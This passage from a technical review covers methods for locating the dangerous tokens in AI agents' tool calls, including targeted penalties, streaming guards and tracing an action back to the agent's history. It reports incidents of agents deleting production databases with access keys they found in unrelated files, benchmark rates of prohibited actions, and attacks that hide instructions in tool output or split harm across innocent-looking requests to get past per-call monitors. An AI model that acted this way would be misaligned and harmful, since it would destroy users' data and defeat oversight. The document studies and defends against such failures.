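In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on TOFU, but their labels marked only the core of each answer. One minus the probability scored 66 on the same scale, and two scores that favour confident predictions did no better than chance. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, beat everything else by at least 6 points. Koh and colleagues point out that entropy carries more information than the probability of the written token. If that token has a probability of 0.5 in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, entropy can range from 0.69, when one alternative has all the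 remaining probability, to about 6.6, when the rest is spread evenly.

Entropy gives a position the same score whichever token is written there. After `plan/` in the December command, `~/` and `build/` would score the same. For tool calls, this is a weakness that these tests can't reveal.

Even the best AUROC in the table is low for a targeted penalty. If a 30-token call has one dangerous token and the table's figures carry over, then at an AUROC of 75, about 7 of the 29 harmless tokens would outrank the dangerous one on average. At 68 about 9 would, and at 54 about 13. The comparison also leaves out rollouts, danger gradients and substitution by a monitor, which are the methods that test or estimate a token's effect on danger.

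### Learning weights from conflict

ATWU starts from the idea that a token is safe to penalise if doing so does not conflict with the behaviour the developer wants to keep. For token $i$, the conflict is

$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta \Big[ R(\theta) - R^* + \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min} \Big]$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the loss on the retained data, $R^*$ is its lowest possible value, $\ell_i$ is the forgetting loss on the token and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest value that loss can take. The conflict is small if some setting of the model's parameters suppresses the token and still handles the retained data almost perfectly. That is possible for an invented author's profession but not for "the".

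Computing $\kappa_i$ directly would require training a model for every token. ATWU instead learns the token weights and the model together, with a budget that fixes what share of tokens it may select. The best solution provably selects only the right tokens under two conditions. First, suppressing all the right tokens together must carry almost no penalty, while suppressing any other token carries a clearly larger one. Second, the budget must not exceed the true share of right tokens.

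In practice, a small scorer computes each weight from the model's hidden state $h_t$, the vector that represents the text up to position $t$ inside the model:

$$z_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t)$$

The vector $w$ starts at zero, so every token begins with a weight of one half. Training then alternates between updating the model for several steps with the scorer fixed and updating the scorer with the model fixed. The model learns to forget the weighted tokens and to keep the retained data. Training on the retained data keeps words like "the" probable, so the forgetting loss on those words stays high. The loss on the professions falls, so the scorer lowers the total loss by moving its limited budget to them. One penalty holds the average weight near the budget, and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

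If the retained data contains many ordinary clean-ups, ATWU could leave `rm` and `-rf` unselected and still select `~/`. But low conflict with the retained data does not mean a token is dangerous. A harmless folder with an unusual name may not appear in that data at all, so suppressing it would not conflict with anything there, and it could score as high as `~/`. The developer also has to guess the budget, which would be one token in six for the December command and perhaps one in thirty for a longer call.

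### Perfect labels with the wrong loss

The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of token choice and loss to separate the effects of the two. They report unlearning quality, which is forgetting minus damage. Forgetting is the percentage fall in the model's score on questions it should no longer answer. That score is based on the most successful of several paraphrases, with and without related examples in the prompt. Damage is the percentage fall in the score on questions the model should still answer. A language model graded the answers.

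| Token weights | Plain gradient ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| Learned by ATWU | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Perfect labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Perfect labels alone add 14.7 points to the top-left figure and the saturated loss alone adds 16.7, but together they add 61.4. Finding the tokens and choosing the loss are therefore separate problems, and solving only one helps much less than solving both. ATWU reached 78.1 with a further change to the loss that softens the penalty on tokens whose weights are still uncertain.

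Plain gradient ascent minimises $\log p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Like FIGA's loss, it has no lower limit. The saturated loss is

$$\ell(p) = p^\beta \log p$$

which is lowest at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, where the push stops.

A developer can't simply copy this loss for tool calls, because training raises the probability of a dangerous token that is already below the target, which is 37% when $\beta = 1$. If `~/` has a probability of 1%, training lowers it only when $\beta$ is below about 0.22. The unlikelihood loss never raises the probability, so it is safer here.

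ATWU's weights also helped DPO, but only slightly. On RWKU, a test of forgetting ten real public figures, they raised DPO's unlearning quality from 0 to 6.4. They raised the saturated loss's score from 51.9 with equal weights to 58.7.

The scorer learns from the examples to be forgotten, so it works poorly when there are few of them. On the smallest of TOFU's three sets, DPO without token weights scored 72.2 and ATWU scored 29.5. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 70.6 and 50.0. A developer with a few dozen dangerous calls would probably have the same problem.

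Reusing a scorer might help. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers froze a finished scorer and used it to train a fresh copy of the model, which raised unlearning quality from 66.6 to 71.6. A scorer trained only on the original model reached 26.1, because that model had memorised the answers and predicted nearly all their tokens confidently, so the scorer had little basis for distinguishing them. An agent with a dangerous habit could present the same difficulty.

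Each result comes from a single run, so small gaps mean little. The full method scored 66.6 in the earlier version and 78.1 in the final one. Selective forgetting is also possible without locating tokens. RMU disturbs the model's internal representation of the unwanted text and uses no token weights. With careful tuning, it scored 85.9 on the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 91.7 for ATWU.

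### Guards that score every token

Streaming guards offer another source of token scores. These classifiers read a chatbot's response as it appears and can stop it partway through. Qwen (2025) built a streaming version of its Qwen3Guard classifier and needed a label for every token in its training data. The team had labels only for whole responses, so it created token labels in three steps:

1. Cut an unsafe response after each token and have several language models continue it. The full version of Qwen3Guard judges the results, and the token passes if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
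2. Ask a large language model whether the text up to that token is *already* unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
3. Find the first token that passes both tests, and give it and every later token the response's label.

The second step is necessary because models may continue a harmful request harmfully regardless of the latest token. In the December example, the risk first exceeds 85% after `~/`, so `~/` would be the boundary if the judge agreed. But the end-of-call token would also be labeled unsafe. A developer who used these labels as a mask would repeat the early mistake of Kovalenko and Redchych, who applied their penalty through the closing tag.

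Qwen tested how promptly the guard reacts, using 813 responses in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. They marked sentences because people agree poorly on individual tokens. The first alarm fell in the marked sentence in about 86% of the responses. On 569 examples that included a model's reasoning, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases. A whole shell command is about as long as a sentence, so this accuracy does not show that the guard could find the dangerous part of a command. The guard also raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row. If `~/` were the first unsafe token, the alarm would come at the end of the call.

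Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses chosen because their unsafe passages were easy to locate. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter streaming model and another guard, SCM, tended to flag responses before the first marked token, which Fang and colleagues attribute to a reaction to keywords. A guard that reacts this way might flag a shell command at `rm -rf`, before any target appears. Their own guard, which monitors features inside an existing classifier, matched the labels better. However, they compared the overall distribution of flag positions with that of the labels, and these can match even if the flags in individual responses are in the wrong places.

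Guards trained without token labels are no more precise at identifying which tokens cause the risk. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small detector to a model's internal states and trains it on labels for whole responses. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight. The risk score rises as the taunts accumulate and first exceeds the threshold at token 105, which is a Markdown formatting mark. By then the user has seen four taunts. The guard withholds the remaining 132 tokens, which contain six more taunts.

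Stopping at the formatting mark is useful, but the mark did not cause the harm. The detector's score reflects everything written so far and happened to cross the threshold there. Training against the mark would teach the model to avoid formatting. Increases in the score would be a better guide than the threshold crossing, for the same reason that jumps in risk are more informative than the point of no return. The increases could still come late if the detector needs several tokens to recognise a taunt.

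Wei and colleagues use such increases to improve their training labels. At first, every token in a harmful response is labeled "harmful". In later rounds, each token's label depends increasingly on how much of the total rise in risk, as measured in the previous round, had occurred by that token. On 1,000 test responses, relabeling reduced false alarms from 137 to 38 but increased misses from 10 to 31. A harmful response counts as detected wherever the guard stops it, so neither count depends on where the alarm occurred.

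### What each error costs

A false positive in a guard interrupts one response, but in a targeted penalty it trains the model against a harmless token. How much damage this does depends on the loss. Suppose the mask for the December command covers `~/` and, by mistake, `rm`. With the probabilities assumed earlier, 99% of the unlikelihood loss's push would fall on `rm`, compared with 9% on the rejected side of DPO. A developer who uses unlikelihood therefore needs a much stricter threshold for marking tokens than one who uses DPO.

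False positives also add up because harmless tokens outnumber dangerous ones. In a 30-token call with one dangerous token, a localiser that wrongly marks 10% of harmless tokens will mark about three of them. Even if it always marks the dangerous token too, only about a quarter of its marks are right.

When a method misses the dangerous token, training leaves that token as likely as before. If the mask is empty, training does nothing, and the agent may repeat the mistake. If the mask covers other tokens, training harms useful behaviour without improving safety, as happens whenever a method marks exactly one token and picks the wrong one.

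In training, missing a dangerous token is usually less harmful than marking a harmless one. The developer can collect the next dangerous call and try again, and a monitor can still block the call before it runs. Damage from false positives is easier to overlook because it may appear only in tasks that nobody tests. Even a correct mask can have side effects outside it, as when LPO without its regulariser produced unparseable programs. When the goal is to block calls, misses are worse, since a deleted home directory does far more harm than an unnecessary question to the user. A guard tuned to block calls will therefore mark too many tokens if a developer reuses its scores for training without changing the threshold.

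### Model calls for one command

The table estimates the work needed to score one 30-token command. A scoring pass runs a model once over existing text, a generated text is one new continuation or rewrite, and a judgement is one use of a monitor or simulator. The figures assume 8 alternatives per position, 64 rollouts per prefix and harm that is visible as soon as the call is complete. For pivotal token search, they also assume a single pivotal token and splits into equal halves.

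| Method | Scoring passes | Generated texts | Judgements | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | 0 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Substitution at every position | 1 | 0 | 241 | Nothing |
| Delta debugging | 0 | 0 | About 10 to 990 | Nothing |
| Rollouts at every position | 0 | 1,920 | 1,920 | Nothing |
| Pivotal token search | 0 | 384 | 385 | Nothing |
| Two trained models | 2 | 0 | 0 | Safe and dangerous calls, two training runs |
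| One model in two contexts | 2 | 0 | 0 | Two prompts |
| Danger gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 0 | The monitor's weights |
| Streaming guard | 1 | 0 | 0 | A trained guard |
| ATWU's scorer, reused | 1 | 0 | 0 | A finished training run |

The diff uses a single judgement, which checks that the rewritten call is harmless. A pass through a streaming guard can take much less compute than a pass through the policy, because the guard can be far smaller. Wei and colleagues found that their detector adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token, or roughly 70 milliseconds for 30 tokens.

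The AUROC figures cover only methods that need one or two passes. Ranking the tokens with one of these methods and then substituting only the top ten would take about 80 judgements instead of 240. At an AUROC of 75, though, the dangerous token would often rank below tenth and be missed.

### A labelled test for tool calls

A good comparison for agents would start with dangerous calls that agents wrote, each stored with the user's request and a copy of the relevant files. Researchers could label each argument by replacing it and running the changed call in a sandbox. People would need to check only the unclear cases, and marking whole arguments should reduce the disagreement that Qwen encountered with tokens. Rollouts would supply a second set of labels, because in mathematics the critical token often differed from the error people had marked.

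The collection should include cases that are likely to fool particular methods:

- habitual mistakes, where the dangerous token is highly probable
- harmless arguments with rare names
- dangerous targets that come first or in the middle, so that marking the last argument does not win by default
- safe calls that closely resemble dangerous ones, in which a localiser should mark nothing.

AUROC can't be computed on the safe calls, because they contain no labelled tokens. Researchers should also report how often the top-ranked argument is the right one, and how many harmless tokens each method marks at the threshold it would use in training. The obvious baselines are random scores and one minus the token's probability. Researchers would need about 350 calls per method to distinguish one that finds the right argument 60% of the time from one that finds it 70% of the time. They should need fewer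 if they test both methods on the same calls.

In the second half of the test, researchers would train an agent with each set of scores. As in the ATWU experiment, they should use the same losses for every localiser and include equal weights and perfect labels for comparison. They would then count each agent's dangerous calls, its malformed calls and the legitimate clean-ups it no longer completes.

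Tests of these methods should judge harm by an action's effect, not its exact text. In the unlearning comparison, a method that penalised only nouns almost matched ATWU when the test checked for verbatim answers, but had less than half of ATWU's unlearning quality when the questions were paraphrased. Similarly, an agent could pass a verbatim test by writing `$HOME` instead of `~/`.

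## When no single token carries the danger

Some dangerous calls have no decisive token, and others have one that training can't usefully penalise. An agent can name the same dangerous target twice, leave out a condition, run an ordinary command on the wrong system, or spread the harm across several calls that are each harmless on their own. Different localisers fail in each case, and sometimes it is better to stop looking for a token.

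### Two fatal arguments

Suppose an agent deletes the home directory under two names:

`rm -rf plan/ ~/ $HOME`

When `rm -rf` is given both `~/` and `$HOME`, replacing either argument with `build/` leaves the other in place. The command stays just as dangerous, so a test that replaces one token at a time gives both arguments a score of zero, while `rm` and `-rf` still get the highest possible score. A danger gradient tends to miss both arguments for the same reason. Rollouts mark `~/` but not `$HOME`, because the risk is already high when the model writes the second name. The deletion search ddmin keeps one name and discards the other. A penalty based on any of these results leaves at least one of the two names as likely as before.

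Replacing both arguments together does remove the danger, so a developer can test groups. A 30-token call has 435 pairs of tokens, and with 8 alternatives at each position, testing every pair takes 27,840 judgements. Testing whole arguments is much easier because this command has only three targets, which form three pairs.

Group tests show which arguments matter together but not how to divide the weight between them. Shapley values do. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the players are the $n$ tokens in a set $N$. Write $v(S)$ for the danger score when the tokens in $S$ stay as the agent wrote them and harmless alternatives replace the rest. The value of token $i$ is

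$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

We start with every token replaced and restore the originals one at a time in a random order, crediting each token with the rise in danger when it returns. A token's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

If `rm -rf` stays fixed and only the targets vary, whichever of the home directory's two names we restore first gets all the credit. Each name comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 1/2.

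| Token | One at a time | Shapley, `rm -rf` fixed | Shapley, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` | 1 | – | 5/12 |
| `-rf` | 1 | – | 5/12 |
| `plan/` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `~/` | 0 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| `$HOME` | 0 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The last column shows the values when `rm` and `-rf` vary too. Then `~/` gets credit only when it is restored after both of them and before `$HOME`, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders of those four tokens. Shapley values are therefore useful for a penalty only if the developer first holds fixed the tokens that have no plausible alternative. The values also shrink as the number of equivalent arguments grows. With three names for the home directory, each would get 1/3, and a fixed threshold could miss all of them. Adding up the values of equivalent arguments before applying the threshold avoids this.

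Exact values require a danger score for every subset of the tokens, or $2^n$ judgements. Five arguments need 32, but 30 tokens need more than a billion. At the speeds Yang measured, that would take about three weeks with AgentTrust's rules and 46 years with DeepSeek-V3. Sampling 200 orders at random reduces a 30-token call to about 6,000 judgements, which take about 10 seconds with the rules. A value near 1/2 then has a standard error of about 0.035.

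### A missing condition

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete customers who have not logged in since 2020. In SQL, the standard language for databases, the agent should write

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2020-01-01';`

but it writes

`DELETE FROM customers;`

Without the `WHERE` clause, the statement deletes every customer. Each of its tokens also appears in the correct version, so a diff marks nothing in the dangerous call. Substitution is worse because it marks the wrong token. Replacing `customers` with the name of a scratch table makes the statement harmless, but `customers` is the table the user named. Replacing the semicolon with `WHERE` produces an unfinished statement that the database rejects, so a developer who discards malformed calls would discard it.

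The mistake is the semicolon, which ends the statement too early. Rollouts can find it because the model can complete the condition after `WHERE`. If the agent usually adds the condition, the risk is low after `customers` and jumps when the semicolon appears. A diff can also find it if modified to mark the token the agent wrote where the correct version inserts text.

Penalising an ending is risky, as the unclosed calls in Kovalenko and Redchych's experiment showed. A preference pair of single tokens, like those from pivotal token search, reduces this risk. The prompt ends with `customers`, the chosen token is `WHERE`, and the rejected token is the semicolon. Training should also include statements that end correctly, so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid semicolons everywhere.

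The same rule applies when a path is cut short. If the agent meant `~/old-repo/` and stopped at `~/`, the token to penalise is the space or end-of-call token after the slash. The rule also applies to the stray folder named `~`, where the agent wrote a tilde instead of an opening quotation mark. When an entire step is missing, such as a backup before a deletion, the agent goes wrong at the token that begins the deletion call. In that case, the problem is more the order of the agent's actions than the text of any one of them.

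### The same call on the wrong system

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It found an access key in an unrelated file and sent this instruction:

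`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

Nine seconds later the data was gone, apparently along with its backups. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy.

Railway later recovered the data. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the key gave access to everything in the customer's account. The interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. Crane complained that Railway's keys could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

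The same instruction would have done little harm on a disposable staging volume, and only the volume's identifier would have been different. Substitution would therefore mark `3d2c42fb-...`, which is right in a sense. But penalising an arbitrary string teaches the agent nothing about the next volume, and the agent may need that string to read or back up this one. Other calls have identical text in staging and production. For example, `DROP TABLE customers;` deletes a table from whichever database the connection settings select.

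A token penalty can still work if the agent's context shows which system it is using. Training could then lower the probability of `volumeDelete` in production without lowering it in staging, but this requires examples of both. If the context doesn't identify the system, no penalty can teach the distinction, and the agent has to learn to check which one it is using first.

In a case similar to PocketOS, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026, and backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, 2026). The right action can also change while an agent works, for example because an approval expires or the recipient of a file changes. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in long interactions of this kind. The models carried out prohibited actions at rates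 ranging from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3.

### Tracing a call to the agent's history

When the call itself looks ordinary, a developer can ask which part of the agent's history led to it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, split the history into components, such as a user message, a stored memory or a tool's output. They reveal these one by one and measure how much each raises the probability of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took:

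$$g_i = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

They then score the sentences within the most influential components. A sentence's score is the sum of two quantities, the drop in the action's log-probability when the sentence is missing and the log-probability with only that sentence present, relative to the full context. The full context cancels out of this sum, which leaves

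$$\phi(s) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

where $C \setminus s$ is the context without sentence $s$. A high score therefore means that the sentence alone supports the action better than everything else does.

In one example, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent issues a refund. The method traces the refund to a memory recording that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. The examples are persuasive, but there are only eight, and the researchers constructed them.

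*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's messages, calls and results. The team used language models to help label the main cause of the final action in each of 1,351 trajectories. They compared Qian and colleagues' incremental method with leave-one-out, which removes one component at a time and measures how much the action's probability falls. The table shows how often each method ranked the main cause of an unsafe action first.

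| Position of the main cause | Cases | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 189 | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Further back | 342 | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| All | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |

Leave-one-out is good at finding a cause right next to the action but much worse at finding an older one. For some trajectories, the team also labelled the earlier steps through which an attacker's influence spread. Leave-one-out placed only 21–29% of these steps among its top three components, depending on the source of the trajectories. This may be partly because later messages repeat or build on earlier ones, so removing an earlier one changes little, just as replacing `~/` changes little when `$HOME` follows.

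A single call can also have several sources. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight. The company's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it called `cancel_reservation`, while the reservation number comes from an earlier message. The paper's method takes a question about one aspect of the call and uses gradients from a small open model to compare the call with a version that lacks that aspect. With Granite 3.3-2B, it ranked the right source first for 57.3% of questions, compared with 32.5% for leave-one-out. With Qwen3.5-2B, leave-one-out was better, at 45.2% against 37.8%. The gradient method needed two forward passes and one backward pass, while leave-one-out needed about 41 forward passes.

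For a targeted penalty, these methods show which contexts to include in the training data. They can also reveal causes that are better fixed outside the model, such as a misleading memory. But they measure what led the agent to write a call, not what made the call dangerous. In the PocketOS case, they might identify the credential problem but would probably miss the evidence that the volume was in production. The agent seems to have ignored that evidence or never looked for it, and information that had no influence gets no score.

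When asked to explain afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whatever caused the action. A better test is to add a sentence to the history stating that the volume belongs to production and see whether the probability of `volumeDelete` falls. If it does, the agent mainly needs to learn to look for that information; otherwise, it also needs to learn to act on it.

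### Harmless calls that add up

Harm can also build up over several calls. In an example from *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to write a function that returns `rm -rf`, then another that returns `/`, and finally a line that joins the two results and runs them. The last call deletes the whole file system but contains only the names of two functions, so a monitor that checks one call at a time finds nothing wrong.

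Substitution still works if the developer replays the whole sequence. Changing `/` to `build/` in the second function makes the final command harmless. But `/` is a poor target for intervention, since a function that returns a slash is ordinary code. The best place to intervene is just before the last call, when all the evidence is available and no damage has been done.

Dai and colleagues train the agent to choose a safe action at that point. Their system, ReDiR, works as follows:

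1. Split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, run the agent on them, and save the history up to the final request. Discard any history in which the harm has already occurred.
2. Give the same model the whole task in one explicit request. Keep an answer that safely ends the task in the format the agent's software expects.
3. Train a small add-on to read the original, divided history and produce eight vectors that steer the model towards that safe answer. The model's own weights don't change.
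4. On harmless tasks, train the add-on to leave the model's predictions as they were.

The team trained on 55 tasks involving files and tested on 295 tasks with eight other kinds of tool. The table shows how often the harmful task succeeded. MAGE, an earlier defence, keeps a separate memory of risks and checks each action before it runs.

| Model | No defence | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
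| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, although with so few tasks the true refusal rate could be as high as 6%. It was much less effective on AgentDojo, a test in which the attack is hidden in a tool's output. It reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-9B only from 20.7% to 13.1%. MAGE reduced it to 1.2%, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

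Token weights also matter in this method, but they apply to the safe answer. The training loss gives four times the normal weight to the first 16 tokens of the answer's reasoning and to the tokens that end the task. In a test of 30 harmful tasks, no attacks succeeded with these weights. Six (20.0%) succeeded without the extra weight on the ending, and 33.3% succeeded without the extra weight on the opening. The exact rates are uncertain because the test was small and two attacks succeeded against the default version in a separate test of the same size. Still, the method doesn't need to find the dangerous token, because the format of the safe answer shows where the decision is.

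The source of the safe answers also mattered. When they came from Kimi-K2.5, a different model, 36.7% of attacks succeeded in the 30-task test. This agrees with the finding in *More is Less* that models learn safety best from their own responses.

### Penalising a span, a call or a run

A developer who can't identify a single dangerous token can penalise something larger. The smallest option is a span, such as all the targets of a deletion command. This suits redundant arguments because the penalty covers every copy, but it also covers any routine argument between them. In the command with two names for the home directory, a span covering all three targets would include one routine argument, `plan/`.

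Penalising the whole call makes sense for actions that are wrong whatever their arguments, such as deleting a volume without being asked. But much of the penalty then falls on tokens the agent needs elsewhere, and DPO on whole turns lowered task success in Kovalenko and Redchych's experiment. A milder version penalises only the tool's name, because the rest of the call follows from it.

Penalising the entire run requires no localiser, so it can be used when harm depends on the order of calls or on a missing check. But it also penalises the good steps in a bad run, as happened with the search agents that lost the ability to write a sensible first query.

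Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, developed a run-level method for harmless requests with a hidden hazard. Acting directly usually works and only occasionally causes a disaster, while checking first is safe but earns slightly less reward. GRPO learns to skip the check. Like GRPO, TAP standardises the rewards within each group of runs, but it gives the worst runs exponentially more weight:

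$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}}, \qquad A_i = 1 - G\,w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the reward of run $i$ minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. $G$ is the number of runs, $\beta$ is −2, and $A_i$ is the push that every token in run $i$ receives. The table shows the calculation for two invented groups of eight runs.

| Run | Number | Reward | Push, GRPO | Push, TAP |
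|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One run causes harm** | | | | |
| Acted directly, succeeded | 5 | 1.0 | +0.42 | +0.98 |
| Checked first | 2 | 0.9 | +0.27 | +0.98 |
| Acted directly, caused harm | 1 | −1.0 | −2.64 | −6.87 |
| **No run causes harm** | | | | |
| Acted directly, succeeded | 6 | 1.0 | +0.58 | +0.96 |
| Checked first | 2 | 0.9 | −1.73 | −2.89 |

When one run in a group causes harm, TAP penalises it much more than GRPO does and stops favouring direct success over checking. When no run causes harm, the careful runs are the worst in the group, and TAP penalises them even more than GRPO does. TAP still shifts the balance towards checking, because it multiplies the penalty for harm by 2.6 and the penalty for checking by only 1.7.

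Dong and colleagues tested the method on SafeTask, their own set of 1,295 tasks, and on CAPE-Bench, where the agent may have to ask for permission. The table shows what percentage of the episodes containing a hazard ended in harm.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6 | 99.7 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8 | 99.3 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, SafeTask | 78.9 | 99.0 | 56.9 |
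| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2 | 86.3 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4 | 86.1 | 27.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAPE-Bench | 50.6 | 98.6 | 25.4 |

TAP beat GRPO every time, and on SafeTask it completed 94–99% of the tasks that had no hazard. But agents trained with it still caused harm in 57–82% of SafeTask's hazardous episodes, which is far too often for unsupervised use. Instructing the untrained OLMo-3-7B to check first worked slightly better than TAP, at 80.0%. Training discourages checking in harm-free groups, which may be one reason for these modest results.

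Multiplying GRPO's negative rewards by eight left harm on SafeTask at 94–96%, because standardising the rewards cancels most of the increase. Models mostly kept their general ability after TAP training, but Gemma-3-4B became worse at recognising when no tool applied, with its score falling from 50.8% to 37.5% on one set of questions.

Training on a safe next action seems better when the developer knows what the agent should have done. It teaches the model what to do instead, and it doesn't penalise the steps before the decision. ReDiR trains the agent to stop, which is right for a malicious request. For an honest request, the safe action would be a check, a backup or a question, followed by the rest of the task. Run-level penalties are more useful when a developer can recognise a bad outcome but can't say which step should have been different.

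### Deciding when to stop looking

The results above suggest a check for deciding whether to target tokens at all, but no study has tested it.

The developer first splits the call into arguments and replaces them one at a time, then in pairs. Each replacement should be one the agent might write, and the new call should still do the legitimate part of the task. To catch missing conditions, the developer also lets the model continue the call from each point where it could have gone on. For a call with six arguments and four alternatives for each, single and paired replacements require 264 judgements, which take about half a second with AgentTrust's rules. The developer then needs to test the successful replacements again in a sandbox, because the rules miss some dangerous calls.

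| Result | Likely problem | What to train on |
|---|---|---|
| One or two replaced arguments make the call safe | Local mistake or redundancy | A penalty on those arguments |
| Only a longer call is safe | Missing condition | A pair of tokens at the early ending |
| Only a different command is safe | Wrong action | A safe next action, or a penalty on the tool's name |
| Only a different identifier or system makes it safe | Context | A check before acting, with examples from both systems |
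| Only changes to earlier calls make it safe | Harm spread over several calls | A safe next action before the last call |
| No small change makes it safe | Unclear | A run-level penalty, or no training on this case |

The limit of two arguments is arbitrary. The number of judgements needed grows rapidly with group size. Replacing enough of any call will also make it harmless, so finding that a call becomes harmless when five of its six arguments are replaced shows little about which ones to penalise.

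A replacement that works on one call may also be a coincidence. If the developer has several incidents of the same kind, the marked arguments should have something in common, such as pointing outside the project folder. PocketOS's volume identifier would fail this test, because the next incident would involve a different volume.
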